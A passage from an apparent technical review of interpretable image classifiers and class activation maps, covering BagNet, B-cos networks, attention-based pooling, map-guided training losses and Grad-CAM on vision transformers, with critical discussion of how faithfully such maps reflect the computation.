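The drawback is that BagNet cannot represent relations between distant parts. Brendel and Bethge give the example of an image with five unconnected wheels, which would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real one, because the network adds up the evidence from the wheels whether or not a frame joins them. Some medical judgements depend on such relations. For example, a radiologist decides whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, and an average of separate patch scores cannot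 directly make that comparison.

Ordinary networks may use these relations less than expected. Masking several parts of an image together had an effect on VGG-16 close to the sum of the effects of masking each part separately, if the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between parts.

In another test, Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares ranked highest in a heatmap and measured ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class. The probability fell to between 0.26 and 0.29 with BagNet's heatmaps, but only to 0.38 with the best of four methods that computed heatmaps from ResNet-50 itself. They conclude that both networks rely on similar image parts. The result also shows that a map from a different model can score better on a masking test than maps from the tested network, so a good score does not prove that a map describes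 that network.

### Sparse BagNet for diabetic eye disease

Small patches suit diabetic retinopathy, whose early signs are tiny lesions scattered over the retina. In *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (2023), Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues trained BagNet with 33-pixel patches on the retinal photographs later used for SoftCAM. They used the same kind of class-evidence layer, with a lasso penalty on the map. The table shows how well the networks separated eyes with at least moderate disease from the rest. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the network detected, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it correctly classified as negative.

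| Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.942 | 0.810 | 0.993 |
| BagNet without penalty | 0.936 | 0.779 | 0.991 |
| BagNet with lasso | 0.928 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The small fall in accuracy consists of missed disease, the error that matters most in screening. Out of 100 diseased cases, ResNet-50 would miss 19 and the sparse BagNet 25. The exact values need some caution, because together they imply that more than a quarter of the test images were positive, while the paper's class proportions give 12 per cent.

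The penalty made the maps much more selective. An ophthalmologist marked the lesions in 15 test images, and the researchers checked how many of the patches with positive scores contained one. The share rose from 21.9 per cent without the penalty to 79.1 per cent with it. When the ophthalmologist looked again at the remaining patches, she judged that almost all probably contained lesions she had missed. This suggests that the true precision was higher, although her second reading was prompted by the model and so was not independent. Clinicians have since graded photographs with the help of such maps.

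When the networks graded the disease on a five-point scale, the penalty lowered overall accuracy only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the sparse network identified none of the severe cases. It classified 95 per cent of them as moderate, along with 70 per cent of cases at the most advanced stage. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the architecture is unsuited to the larger lesions of these stages. Patch size cannot be the whole reason, because the version without the penalty used the same patches and graded 52 per cent of severe cases correctly. A more likely cause is the penalty combined with the rarity of these cases. The two most advanced grades made up only 4 per cent of the images, so leaving their maps almost empty raises the cross-entropy only slightly and reduces the penalty. Anyone using a penalised map should therefore check the results for each class separately.

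### Bringing back wider context

*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) combines information across patches before scoring them. The model computes features with BagNet or ResNet-50, then applies self-attention, the main operation of transformers. Self-attention replaces the features at each position with an average of features from other positions, weighted by how well their features match. The model does this only within square windows of the grid. It also repeats the operation on a half-resolution copy, where the same window covers twice the width, and adds the two results. The last layer is a class-evidence layer like SoftCAM's.

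The map's values still reflect local evidence, but less strictly than BagNet's. BagNet's grid positions are eight pixels apart, so a window of ten positions spans 9 × 8 + 33 = 105 pixels. The half-resolution window spans about 185 pixels of the 512-pixel image, and a later convolution extends this slightly. A value can depend on anything within that area and may not appear over the patch that supplied the evidence. Suppose a patch containing a lesion has a value of 4 and its empty neighbour has a value of 0. If attention gives both positions an equal mixture of the two, the map shows 2 and 2 instead. The logit is unchanged, but half the evidence now appears over healthy tissue.

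With ResNet-50 in place of BagNet, each position already has a receptive field of 427 pixels before any attention, so the map has hardly any built-in locality. (This version of ResNet-50 applies some strides in different layers from the one with a 483-pixel field.)

The researchers tested the models on the same retinal photographs and on 34,079 images of age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. The table gives accuracy on five grades of severity for the first set and six for the second.

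| Network | Weights (millions) | Diabetic retinopathy | Macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.857 | 0.782 |
| BagNet | 16.3 | 0.859 | 0.745 |
| BagNet hybrid | 62.9 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| BagNet hybrid with lasso | 62.9 | 0.853 | 0.773 |
| ResNet-50 hybrid with lasso | 69.7 | 0.847 | 0.786 |

On diabetic retinopathy, BagNet did not trail ResNet-50, so the hybrid's wider context had no gap to close. On macular degeneration, where lesions are often larger, the hybrid closed more than half of the gap between BagNet and ResNet-50. This fits the idea that some cases need wider context, but the hybrid also has almost four times as many weights as BagNet, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

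On 81 photographs with outlined lesions, the maps from the BagNet hybrid with the lasso had the highest precision of all the models, including plain BagNet. Djoumessi and colleagues credit the attention module, but the lasso is at least as plausible an explanation, since it had already raised BagNet's precision sharply without attention. They also report that the hybrid reduced the failure on advanced disease.

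### B-cos networks: one set of weights for each image

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, kept large receptive fields and changed what each unit of the network computes. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the products. The result equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies by further powers of the cosine:

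output = (ŵ · x) |cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹

With B = 1, this is an ordinary unit with weights of length 1. The researchers mostly used B = 2. Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 0). The ordinary output is 3. The input has length 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, and the B-cos output for B = 2 is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Moving the factor of 0.6 into the weights gives effective weights of (0.6, 0), so the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0.

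Every layer works this way. For a given image, layer j multiplies its input by a matrix of effective weights Vⱼ, and because the layers add no constants, the whole network with L layers reduces to

f(x) = V_L ⋯ V₂ V₁ x = W(x) x

W(x) is the product of the matrices and has one row of pixel weights per class. If one layer multiplied a value by 0.6 and the next by 0.5, together they would multiply it by 0.3. The contribution of pixel value i to class c is W(x)_ci xᵢ, and these contributions add up exactly to the class's logit. Completeness therefore holds here for pixels, rather than for grid positions as in a CAM.

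Constants, also called biases, would break this. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that biases accounted for most of the difference between the two leading classes in some small networks, and a pixel map would not have shown their contribution. They therefore removed the biases from their convolutional networks. Their transformers still add a learned vector to mark each patch's position, so the maps for those networks are not quite complete.

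### How training makes the weights readable

An exact summary is useful only if people can interpret it. A B-cos unit cannot output more than the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when its weights point in the same direction as the input. Training raises the logit of the correct class, so it also turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class. A higher B strengthens this effect by suppressing poorly aligned units more. The resulting rows of W(x) often look like coloured drawings of the object. To show them in colour, the researchers encode each pixel with six values, which are red, green and blue, and 1 minus each of these. This encoding also lets black pixels, which would otherwise be all zeros, contribute to the output.

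On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent but improved localisation considerably. The maximum-output explanation fits these simple networks best. Later versions still favour well-aligned inputs, but they include normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the length of the weights has no effect wherever such a layer follows.

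To measure localisation, the researchers arranged nine photographs of different classes in a 3 by 3 grid and computed the map for one class at a time. The score is the share of positive contributions that fall in the correct photograph, so a uniform map would score 11 per cent. A B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2 per cent with its own maps. Integrated Gradients scored 57.5 per cent on the same network and 26.9 per cent on an ordinary ResNet-50. Grad-CAM also did well, though its maps are much coarser. The grids contain only photographs that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, so the test leaves out harder cases. It measures whether a map separates classes, but not whether it highlights the right pixels within a photograph.

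Most convolutional networks lost little accuracy on ImageNet in their B-cos versions. Böhle and colleagues report 75.9 per cent for the B-cos ResNet-50 and 76.1 per cent for the ordinary version. With a longer training schedule, the B-cos version reached 79.5 per cent, 1.4 points below its counterpart. Some designs lost more. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, lost 5.0 points, and the smallest vision transformer lost 10.3. When the researchers also removed the biases from the ordinary networks, most of the losses for the standard convolutional networks disappeared. The first B-cos networks also took up to 60 per cent longer to train and run.

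### Converting a trained network

Training from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Arya and colleagues convert existing networks. Many ordinary networks compute W(x)x plus a constant for each image, because a unit that sets negative values to zero either passes its input on or blocks it. This makes them close to B-cos networks with B = 1 and biases. To convert one, the researchers adapt its first layer to accept six colour values without changing the layer's output, set B to 2, remove the biases and train the network further.

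The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos, trained from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, stronger weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

Some converted networks beat the originals, but they also received up to 90 more epochs of training, so the gains may not come from conversion itself. The stronger ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points and finished below the 79.5 per cent that a B-cos version reached with long training from scratch. On average, converted networks matched the from-scratch networks in the middle column with about a fifth as much training. Reaching the accuracy in the last column took longer.

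An ablation on ResNet-18 shows that a linear summary can be exact and still score poorly in the grid test. The summary of the ordinary network scored 21.4 per cent. Fine-tuning the network with its biases raised the score to 47.2 per cent, and fine-tuning it without them raised the score to 87.6 per cent, about the same as a B-cos network trained from scratch.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, with some loss of accuracy. The maps for its ordinary image-text similarity were diffuse. The researchers sharpened them by giving more weight to the positions that best matched the text, but the sharpened maps explain a different score from the one CLIP outputs. *B-cos LM* (2025) extends the conversion to language models.

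### What an exact sum leaves open

W(x) is exact for one image but changes from image to image, so the contributions do not predict how the output would change if the image were altered. *SIC* (2025), which uses B-cos explanations in an image classifier, acknowledges that W(x) varies between images, and argues that the explanations are faithful by treating it as fixed for the image in question. A pixel that contributes nothing can still have a large effect by changing how much weight the others receive. In the example with input (3, 4), the second input contributed 0, but setting it to zero would raise the output from 1.8 to 3 because the input would then align exactly with the weights.

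In an ordinary network, W(x) is the gradient, so the linear summary predicts the effect of very small changes to the input. It does not do so in a B-cos network with B above 1, because a small change to the input also changes the effective weights. Multiplying each input in the example by its true gradient gives 2.95 and −1.15. These also add up to 1.8, but the second input now counts as evidence against the output. More than one explanation can therefore satisfy completeness. The B-cos contributions follow the network's computation, but treating the cosine as part of the weight is a choice about how to divide a product.

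The baseline for a pixel's contribution is also unclear. A pixel would contribute nothing to any class if all six of its values were zero, but the six values of a real pixel always add up to 3. The contribution therefore does not measure the effect of replacing the pixel with black, grey or any other colour.

Even a map that correctly describes the computation can be hard to use. Böhle and colleagues found networks in which the edges of the image added a large amount to every class's score, while the object lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The maps therefore correctly highlighted the edges. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object stand out, and changing the training targets made networks less likely to classify images this way.

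### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Pixels that can affect one value | What a bright spot supports |
|---|---|---|
| SoftCAM on ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | This grid position raised the logit |
| BagNet | One patch, up to 33 pixels wide | These pixels raised the logit, and would add the same score in any image |
| BagNet hybrid | An area up to about 185 pixels wide | Something in this area raised the logit |
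| B-cos | All of the image, through the pixel's weight | This pixel has a large share of the sum for this image |

B-cos maps have the finest resolution, usually with little loss of accuracy, so they are a good choice for photographs where the shape of an object matters. BagNet's maps are coarser, but they support a stronger inference because a patch's score doesn't depend on the rest of the image. For scattered lesions, this independence seems more useful than fine detail, provided that the network still detects the advanced stages. With B-cos, a user has to edit the image and run the network again to find out whether a lesion changed the result.

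The training loss also affects how to read the maps. B-cos networks learn a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, which avoids the shift ambiguity of the original CAM. BagNet and the hybrid use softmax and still have this ambiguity, so they need difference maps, even though each BagNet score is computed from known pixels.

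## Learned pooling and training losses placed on the map

SoftCAM and BagNet compute a logit by averaging the class-evidence map, so a position over empty sky counts as much as one over a bird. CALM learns how much each position counts, but it averages probabilities and loses accuracy on ImageNet. Other designs also learn a weight for each position, but still add up logits. A designer can also change the training loss to penalize evidence in the wrong place.

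### Learning how much each position counts

In multiple-instance learning, a label applies to a whole collection but not to its individual items. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to time series, such as the electricity use of a kitchen appliance, with time points in place of grid positions. Its framework, MILLET, keeps the convolutional layers of an existing network and replaces global average pooling with one of four pooling rules.

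Let A(p) = b + Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p) be the score for one class at position p, as in SoftCAM. A small extra branch computes a weight a(p) between 0 and 1 from the features at that position. If the classifier is a single linear layer, the four rules are

Instance: S = (1/N) Σₚ A(p)

Attention: S = b + (1/N) Σₚ a(p) Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

Additive: S = (1/N) Σₚ [ b + Σₖ wₖ a(p) fₖ(p) ]

Conjunctive: S = (1/N) Σₚ a(p) A(p)

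Instance pooling is SoftCAM's rule. With a linear classifier, attention and additive pooling give the same logit, and conjunctive pooling, which Early and colleagues introduced, differs only in also multiplying the constant b by the attention weights. They expect conjunctive pooling to work better because the attention branch cannot alter the features before they reach the classifier, but this hardly matters when the classifier is linear. The rules differ more when the classifier has several layers. Additive and conjunctive pooling still add up one score per position, but attention pooling merges the positions before the non-linear steps, so its logit can no longer be split exactly into scores for each position.

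Suppose two positions have scores of 4 and −1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.2. Conjunctive pooling averages the weighted scores, so the positions contribute 1.8 and −0.1 to a logit of 1.7, compared with 1.5 for a plain average. The map should show the product of weight and score, a(p)A(p). For attention pooling, MILLET displays only the weight a(p), which is the same for every class. A second class with scores of −4 and 1 would therefore get the same map, even though the first position counts heavily against that class.

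On 85 public datasets, conjunctive pooling raised average accuracy over three network designs from 0.841 to 0.846. The new models also used each point's position in the series and extra regularisation, so this small gain may not come from the pooling. To test the maps, the researchers generated web-traffic series with patterns inserted at known times. They removed points in order of importance and measured how much faster the prediction decayed than with random removal. MILLET scored 17.5 and CAM 15.4. The two were almost level at ranking the inserted points first, with scores of 0.612 and 0.607. These figures use the best pooling rule for each network, which favours MILLET.

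### Reweighting features inside the network

The Attention Branch Network applies its weights earlier. Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, cut an existing classifier in two and insert a branch at the cut. The branch resembles SoftCAM: it computes one map per class, averages each map and applies softmax. A further filter merges the class maps into a single map M(p) with values between 0 and 1, which reweights the features before they enter the second half of the network:

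f′ₖ(p) = (1 + M(p)) fₖ(p)

The training loss is the sum of the classification losses of the branch and of the second half, and the second half makes the final prediction.

This design's final score can't be split exactly by position, because the second half contains further layers that mix positions non-linearly. The branch's class maps average to the branch's own logits, which belong to a different prediction. The map that users see, M(p), covers all classes at once. Because of the 1 in the formula, a position with M(p) = 0 keeps its features unchanged and the brightest position has them doubled, so a dark area in the map isn't an area the network doesn't use. When Fukui and colleagues left out the 1, accuracy was lower in four of five networks.

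The branch improves classification accuracy. On ImageNet it lowered the error of a 152-layer ResNet from 22.19 to 21.37 per cent and that of a version of VGG-16 from 26.24 to 25.55 per cent, whereas the conversion that CAM requires raised the VGG-16 error to 27.42 per cent. The branch adds layers and a second loss, and either could explain the gain. Fukui and colleagues compared the maps with those of CAM and Grad-CAM only through examples, which provide little evidence about faithfulness.

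L-CAM, introduced in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism* (Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2022), also learns a map, but keeps the trained classifier frozen. It learns a new set of channel weights for each class. The weighted sum of feature maps, squeezed to between 0 and 1, masks either the feature maps or the image, and the frozen network classifies the result. Training adjusts the new weights so that the network still predicts its original class, and penalises bright maps and abrupt changes between neighbouring positions. After training, producing a map takes only one forward pass.

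L-CAM is a post-hoc explanation. On ResNet-50 the linear head's own weights would split the logit exactly, but L-CAM replaces them with weights that keep masked images recognisable, which is close to what the average-drop test measures. On 2,000 ImageNet images, the version that masks the image had an average drop of 13.0 per cent for VGG-16, compared with 32.1 for Grad-CAM. For ResNet-50 the figures were 11.1 and 13.6 per cent, but Grad-CAM did slightly better with only the top 15 per cent of pixels kept.

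| Design | What produces the final logit | Exact split by position |
|---|---|---|
| Instance pooling, SoftCAM | Average of A(p) | Yes |
| Conjunctive pooling | Average of a(p)A(p) | Yes |
| Additive pooling | Average of the scores of the reweighted features | Yes |
| Attention pooling | Classifier applied to the averaged, reweighted features | Only with a linear classifier, and a(p) alone is not the split |
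| Attention Branch Network | Further layers applied to the reweighted features | No |
| L-CAM | The original classifier, without the map | No |

### Penalising evidence in the wrong place

A class map is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so training can change the weights to change the map. Eshghi and colleagues group together methods that alter a convolutional network's training, pooling or guidance, and say these methods aim to improve localisation. Some researchers also hope that a network whose map places the evidence on the object will stop relying on the background.

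*Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Guided Attention Inference Networks (GAIN), which compute a Grad-CAM map during training and add two losses to the classification loss. The first needs no annotation. GAIN erases the highlighted region from the image, runs the network again and penalises any remaining score for the class, which pushes the map to cover everything the network can use to recognise the object. The second loss penalises the squared difference between the map and an outline drawn by a person.

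They trained VGG networks on 10,582 photographs from Pascal VOC 2012 and used the maps to train a separate system that outlines objects. The overlap with the true outlines rose from 50.7 to 55.3 per cent with the erasing loss alone, to 58.3 per cent with 200 outlined images added, and to 60.5 per cent with 1,464.

To test whether the classifier itself had changed, Li and colleagues collected 50 photographs of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

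| Training | Standard validation images | Boats without water | Water without boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 83 | 42 | 30 |
| With the erasing loss | 90 | 48 | 62 |
| With 9 boat outlines as well | 93 | 64 | 68 |
| With 78 boat outlines as well | 94 | 84 | 84 |

This is good evidence despite the small test set, because it measures predictions instead of maps. But it does not show that the map caused the improvement. The erasing loss also trains the network to give a low boat score to pictures with the boat removed, and that training alone could explain much of the improvement on empty water.

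GAIN's losses act on a Grad-CAM map, which need not match what VGG computes. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, avoided this problem with AxialNet. The network scores each slice of a scan with one fully connected layer and averages the slice scores. Both steps are linear, so the exact split that Draelos and Carin had proved for HiResCAM carries over to whole scans. Their mask loss is

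L_mask = −Σ log(1 − ã(p))

where ã(p) is the map's value and the sum covers only forbidden positions, those outside the organs where the abnormality can occur. A value of 0 there costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.9 costs 2.30. The loss does not require the map to fill the organ.

Draelos and Carin used a dataset of 36,316 scans with 80 abnormality labels. They generated the allowed regions automatically, because marking them by hand would have taken about 30 years at one second per annotation. Software extracted the location of each abnormality from the radiologist's report, and image processing outlined the lungs and the area around the heart. The mask loss raised the share of highlighted evidence inside the allowed organs from 20.7 to 27.6 per cent. Draelos and Carin describe this as a 33 per cent improvement, but most of the highlighted evidence still lay outside those organs. When measured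 with Grad-CAM, the share rose only from 20.1 to 21.4 per cent, so a user of that method would have missed most of the change.

On a smaller subset, AxialNet ranked a random positive scan above a random negative one 67.5 per cent of the time for the median abnormality, compared with 66.3 per cent for an earlier network without an exact split. This comparison tests the architecture, not the mask loss. The researchers don't think the model is accurate enough for clinical use yet.

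### Which loss works best

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four losses on photographs from Pascal VOC 2007 and COCO. They used bounding boxes, which are quicker to draw than outlines. In the table, m(p) is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, A⁺ is the positive part of the map, and a hat means divided by the largest absolute value. The example has four positions, with map values of 1 and 0.5 inside the box and 0.5 and 0 outside. The last column shows each loss after the 0.5 outside the box drops to 0.

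| Loss | Formula | Example | Outside evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −Σ m A⁺ / Σ A⁺ | −0.75 | −1 |
| L1 | (1/N) Σ \|m − Â⁺\| | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | −Σ m log Â⁺ / Σ m | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| RRR* | Σ (1 − m) Â² | 0.25 | 0 |

The cross-entropy loss is unaffected by the background. L1 still penalizes a map that does not fill the box, although boxes usually contain some background. The energy loss and RRR* are minimized once the map has nothing outside the box.

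The energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of positive evidence inside the boxes, and L1 gave the best trade-off between classification and overlap with the boxes. This is unsurprising, since each loss closely matches the measure on which it did best. In a more independent check, using outlines that played no part in training, the energy loss put more of the evidence within the boxes on the object itself. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50 per cent barely worsened its results but made L1's much worse.

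Guiding pixel-level maps worked best for B-cos networks. With the energy loss, one B-cos network had 71.7 per cent of its evidence inside the boxes and an F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, of 79.4 per cent. The ordinary ResNet-50 with the largest share of evidence inside the boxes reached 55.8 per cent, with an F1 score of 69.0 per cent. Using boxes for only 25 images, 1 per cent of the VOC training set, raised the share for B-cos by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. Some guided networks of other types improved on both measures, but better localisation generally came with lower accuracy. That trade-off makes sense when the test images contain the same useful background as the training images.

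Rao and colleagues also used a dataset in which every waterbird in training appears over water and every landbird over land. With bounding boxes for 1 per cent of the images, the energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4 to 56.1 per cent, and the L1 loss raised it to 51.1 per cent. Guidance changed the predictions, but even the better result is only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two classes.

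### How a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

A network trained with a penalty on its map may stop using an unwanted cue, such as water, or it may keep using the cue in a way the map doesn't show, because either can lower the penalty. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately produced the second outcome by fine-tuning standard networks with a penalty on their heatmaps. This radically altered the Grad-CAM maps without hurting accuracy.

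The risk is greatest when the map is not the last step of the computation. In the Attention Branch Network, later layers can use features from areas that are dark on the map. In GAIN, VGG's fully connected layers can respond to evidence that Grad-CAM puts in the wrong place. The erasing loss limits this by testing what the network still recognises after the highlighted region is erased.

When a map feeds into later layers, its shape can also encode the class. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that this can happen when one model learns to select the important inputs while another learns to predict the class from that selection. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) gives a simple example using handwritten digits surrounded by four solid rectangles. The learned masks often kept rectangles and hid the digit, yet the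 classifier was about 99 per cent accurate because the choice of rectangles encoded the digit. When the researchers added random transparent patches to the masks, accuracy fell to about 33 per cent for some digits. Training with such patches made the masks focus on the digits.

The Attention Branch Network could learn such a code, since its map and its later layers train together. L-CAM's classifier is frozen and cannot learn one, though a mask may still exploit how the classifier responds to unusual images. Conjunctive pooling rules out such a code after the map, because only an average follows and no later layer can use the map's shape.

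Even an exact split can still hide evidence. Because of the shift ambiguity, a network that uses softmax can lower every class's score over the water equally, which clears the boat map there. GAIN, AxialNet and the networks of Rao and colleagues prevent this by making a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. But a network with a constant outside the map could subtract a large enough amount from every position and add it to the constant, leaving the logit unchanged. A loss that includes only positive values would then detect nothing over the water. SoftCAM prevents this by including the constant in its map, and B-cos convolutional networks have no constants. RRR* discourages it by penalising negative values too.

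Large receptive fields give the model another way to use the background despite the penalty. Earlier layers can carry information about the water to a grid position over the boat, where the penalty does not apply. SoftCAM, conjunctive pooling and AxialNet do not prevent this, because the map still adds up to the logit. A B-cos map assigns contributions to pixels, but water pixels with no contribution can still change the weights that the boat pixels receive. BagNet does limit the problem, because background more than a patch width from the box cannot affect any score inside it. This conclusion comes from BagNet's architecture, not from an experiment with a guided BagNet.

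### Shortcuts without a location

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether better maps and better predictions go together. They built two X-ray tasks, each with a shortcut whose link to the diagnosis reversed between training and testing. For enlarged hearts the shortcut was the hospital system, and for pneumonia it was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They trained an 18-layer ResNet in several ways. GradMask penalises pixel gradients outside an allowed region. Activation matching trains the network to produce similar internal features whether or not the pixels outside that region are scrambled. The table gives the chance that the network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, followed by the overlap between a pixel-level map (Integrated Gradients) and the allowed region.

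| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| On images with the outside scrambled | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.08 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.08 |

For pneumonia, activation matching improved the predictions most but had the worst map, while GradMask had one of the best maps but predicted no better than chance. The pneumonia overlaps are all so low that their order means little, and the samples were small. The enlarged-heart results are harder to dismiss. Scrambling gave the best predictions there, with a much lower overlap than the other two methods. But maps and predictions improved together in an artificial task where the shortcut was a box in a fixed corner.

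Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular region of the image. Scanners can differ in contrast across the whole image, for example, so a network could recognise the hospital from the lungs themselves. Its map would then accurately highlight only the lungs, and neither a smaller receptive field nor a better loss on the map would remove the shortcut. Guidance can also lower performance if there is no shortcut to remove. When hospital and disease were unrelated in training, activation matching lowered the enlarged-heart score from 0.93 to 0.63, while GradMask left it practically unchanged at 0.94.

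## Class activation maps in transformers and vision-language models

A CAM can divide a logit exactly among the locations in a grid of features because the classifier averages those features and applies a linear head. A vision transformer (ViT) starts from a grid of image patches, but many versions never average the patch features.

### Patch tokens and the class token

A common model, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which starts out the same for every image. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers.

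In each layer, self-attention lets every token collect information from all the others. The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. For token i, it then calculates

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of the query vector. The attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to one over all tokens j. The layer does this in 12 parallel heads, adds the combined result to the token's previous features, and then applies a small non-linear network to each token separately. Each token can therefore respond to the whole image after the first layer.

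Many ViTs classify from the class token alone. If tₖ(cls) is its final value in channel k, the logit is

S = b + Σₖ wₖ tₖ(cls)

This formula has no sum over positions, so CAM cannot split the logit into contributions from each position. Applying the same weights to the patch tokens would produce a map, but its values would not add up to the logit.

The original algebra still works if a ViT averages its final patch tokens and applies a linear head to the average:

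S = b + (1/N) Σₚ Σₖ wₖ tₖ(p)

The inner sum is the CAM, M(p). The split is exact provided that nothing non-linear comes between the averaging and the head. However, it divides the logit among the final tokens rather than the image patches. As in the BagNet hybrid, attention can move evidence away from the patch that supplied it, but here a token can receive evidence from anywhere in the image. Each layer adds its result to the token's earlier features, so evidence is unlikely to move completely, but the architecture does not prevent it.

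### Grad-CAM on reshaped tokens

To apply Grad-CAM to a ViT, software usually drops the class token, arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treats the 768 features as channels. The map depends on where in the network these tokens come from. After the last attention step, the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token. If the classifier uses only the class token, patch tokens taken after that step have zero gradients and the map is blank.

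One remedy is to take the features from before an attention step. Another is to compute the channel weights from the class token's gradients and apply them to the patch tokens, although a channel may not mean the same thing in both. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer where features can be taken and two ways to weight them, which gives 144 possible maps for one image and class in a 12-layer model. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more convincing than those from the last layer.

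"Grad-CAM on a ViT" is therefore an incomplete description of a method, and researchers can choose the map that looks best. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a related method on transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or built on earlier work that described one, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks.

### Passing relevance back through attention

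A single layer's attention weights only partly explain a transformer's classification because they leave out what the other layers do. A method called rollout combines the layers by averaging each layer's attention over its heads, adding the identity matrix to represent the features that each token keeps, and multiplying the resulting matrices. Rollout does not use the class score, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, it produces the same map for both classes.

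*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) makes the map depend on the class. The method assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen class and passes it back through the network. Each layer divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 4, 2 and −1, they receive two thirds, one third and none of the relevance. Extra scaling keeps the total at 1 through attention and the additions within layers, where the basic rule would lose relevance or produce enormous values.

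At each attention matrix A, they multiply the relevance R by the gradient ∇A of the class score, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix I:

Ā = I + mean over heads of max(0, ∇A × R)

They then multiply these matrices across layers and take the row for the class token. The relevance adds up to 1 in every layer, but the values in the finished map don't, because the gradients, the clipping and the last multiplication change the total. The map is therefore not an exact split of the logit.

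Chefer and colleagues tested a ViT on ImageNet by masking between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and measuring average accuracy. They also compared the maps with object outlines. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Method | Accuracy, most relevant pixels masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
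| Attention in the last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Relevance propagation | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

Relevance propagation did best on all three measures. But rollout came fairly close on the masking tests without using the class, which suggests that these tests mainly measure how well a method finds the most prominent object. The examples with two objects are more informative about class evidence. In those, only relevance propagation and Grad-CAM gave different maps for the two classes, and Grad-CAM's were poor. Grad-CAM was tested in only one of its many possible adaptations, which used the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map.

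### TS-CAM: multiplying scores by attention

*TS-CAM* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) replaced the classifier on the class token with a convolutional layer over the final patch tokens. The layer produces one map per class, and the network averages each map to get that class's logit, so the map splits the logit exactly among the positions. The design is close to SoftCAM, except that each filter covers 3 by 3 positions.

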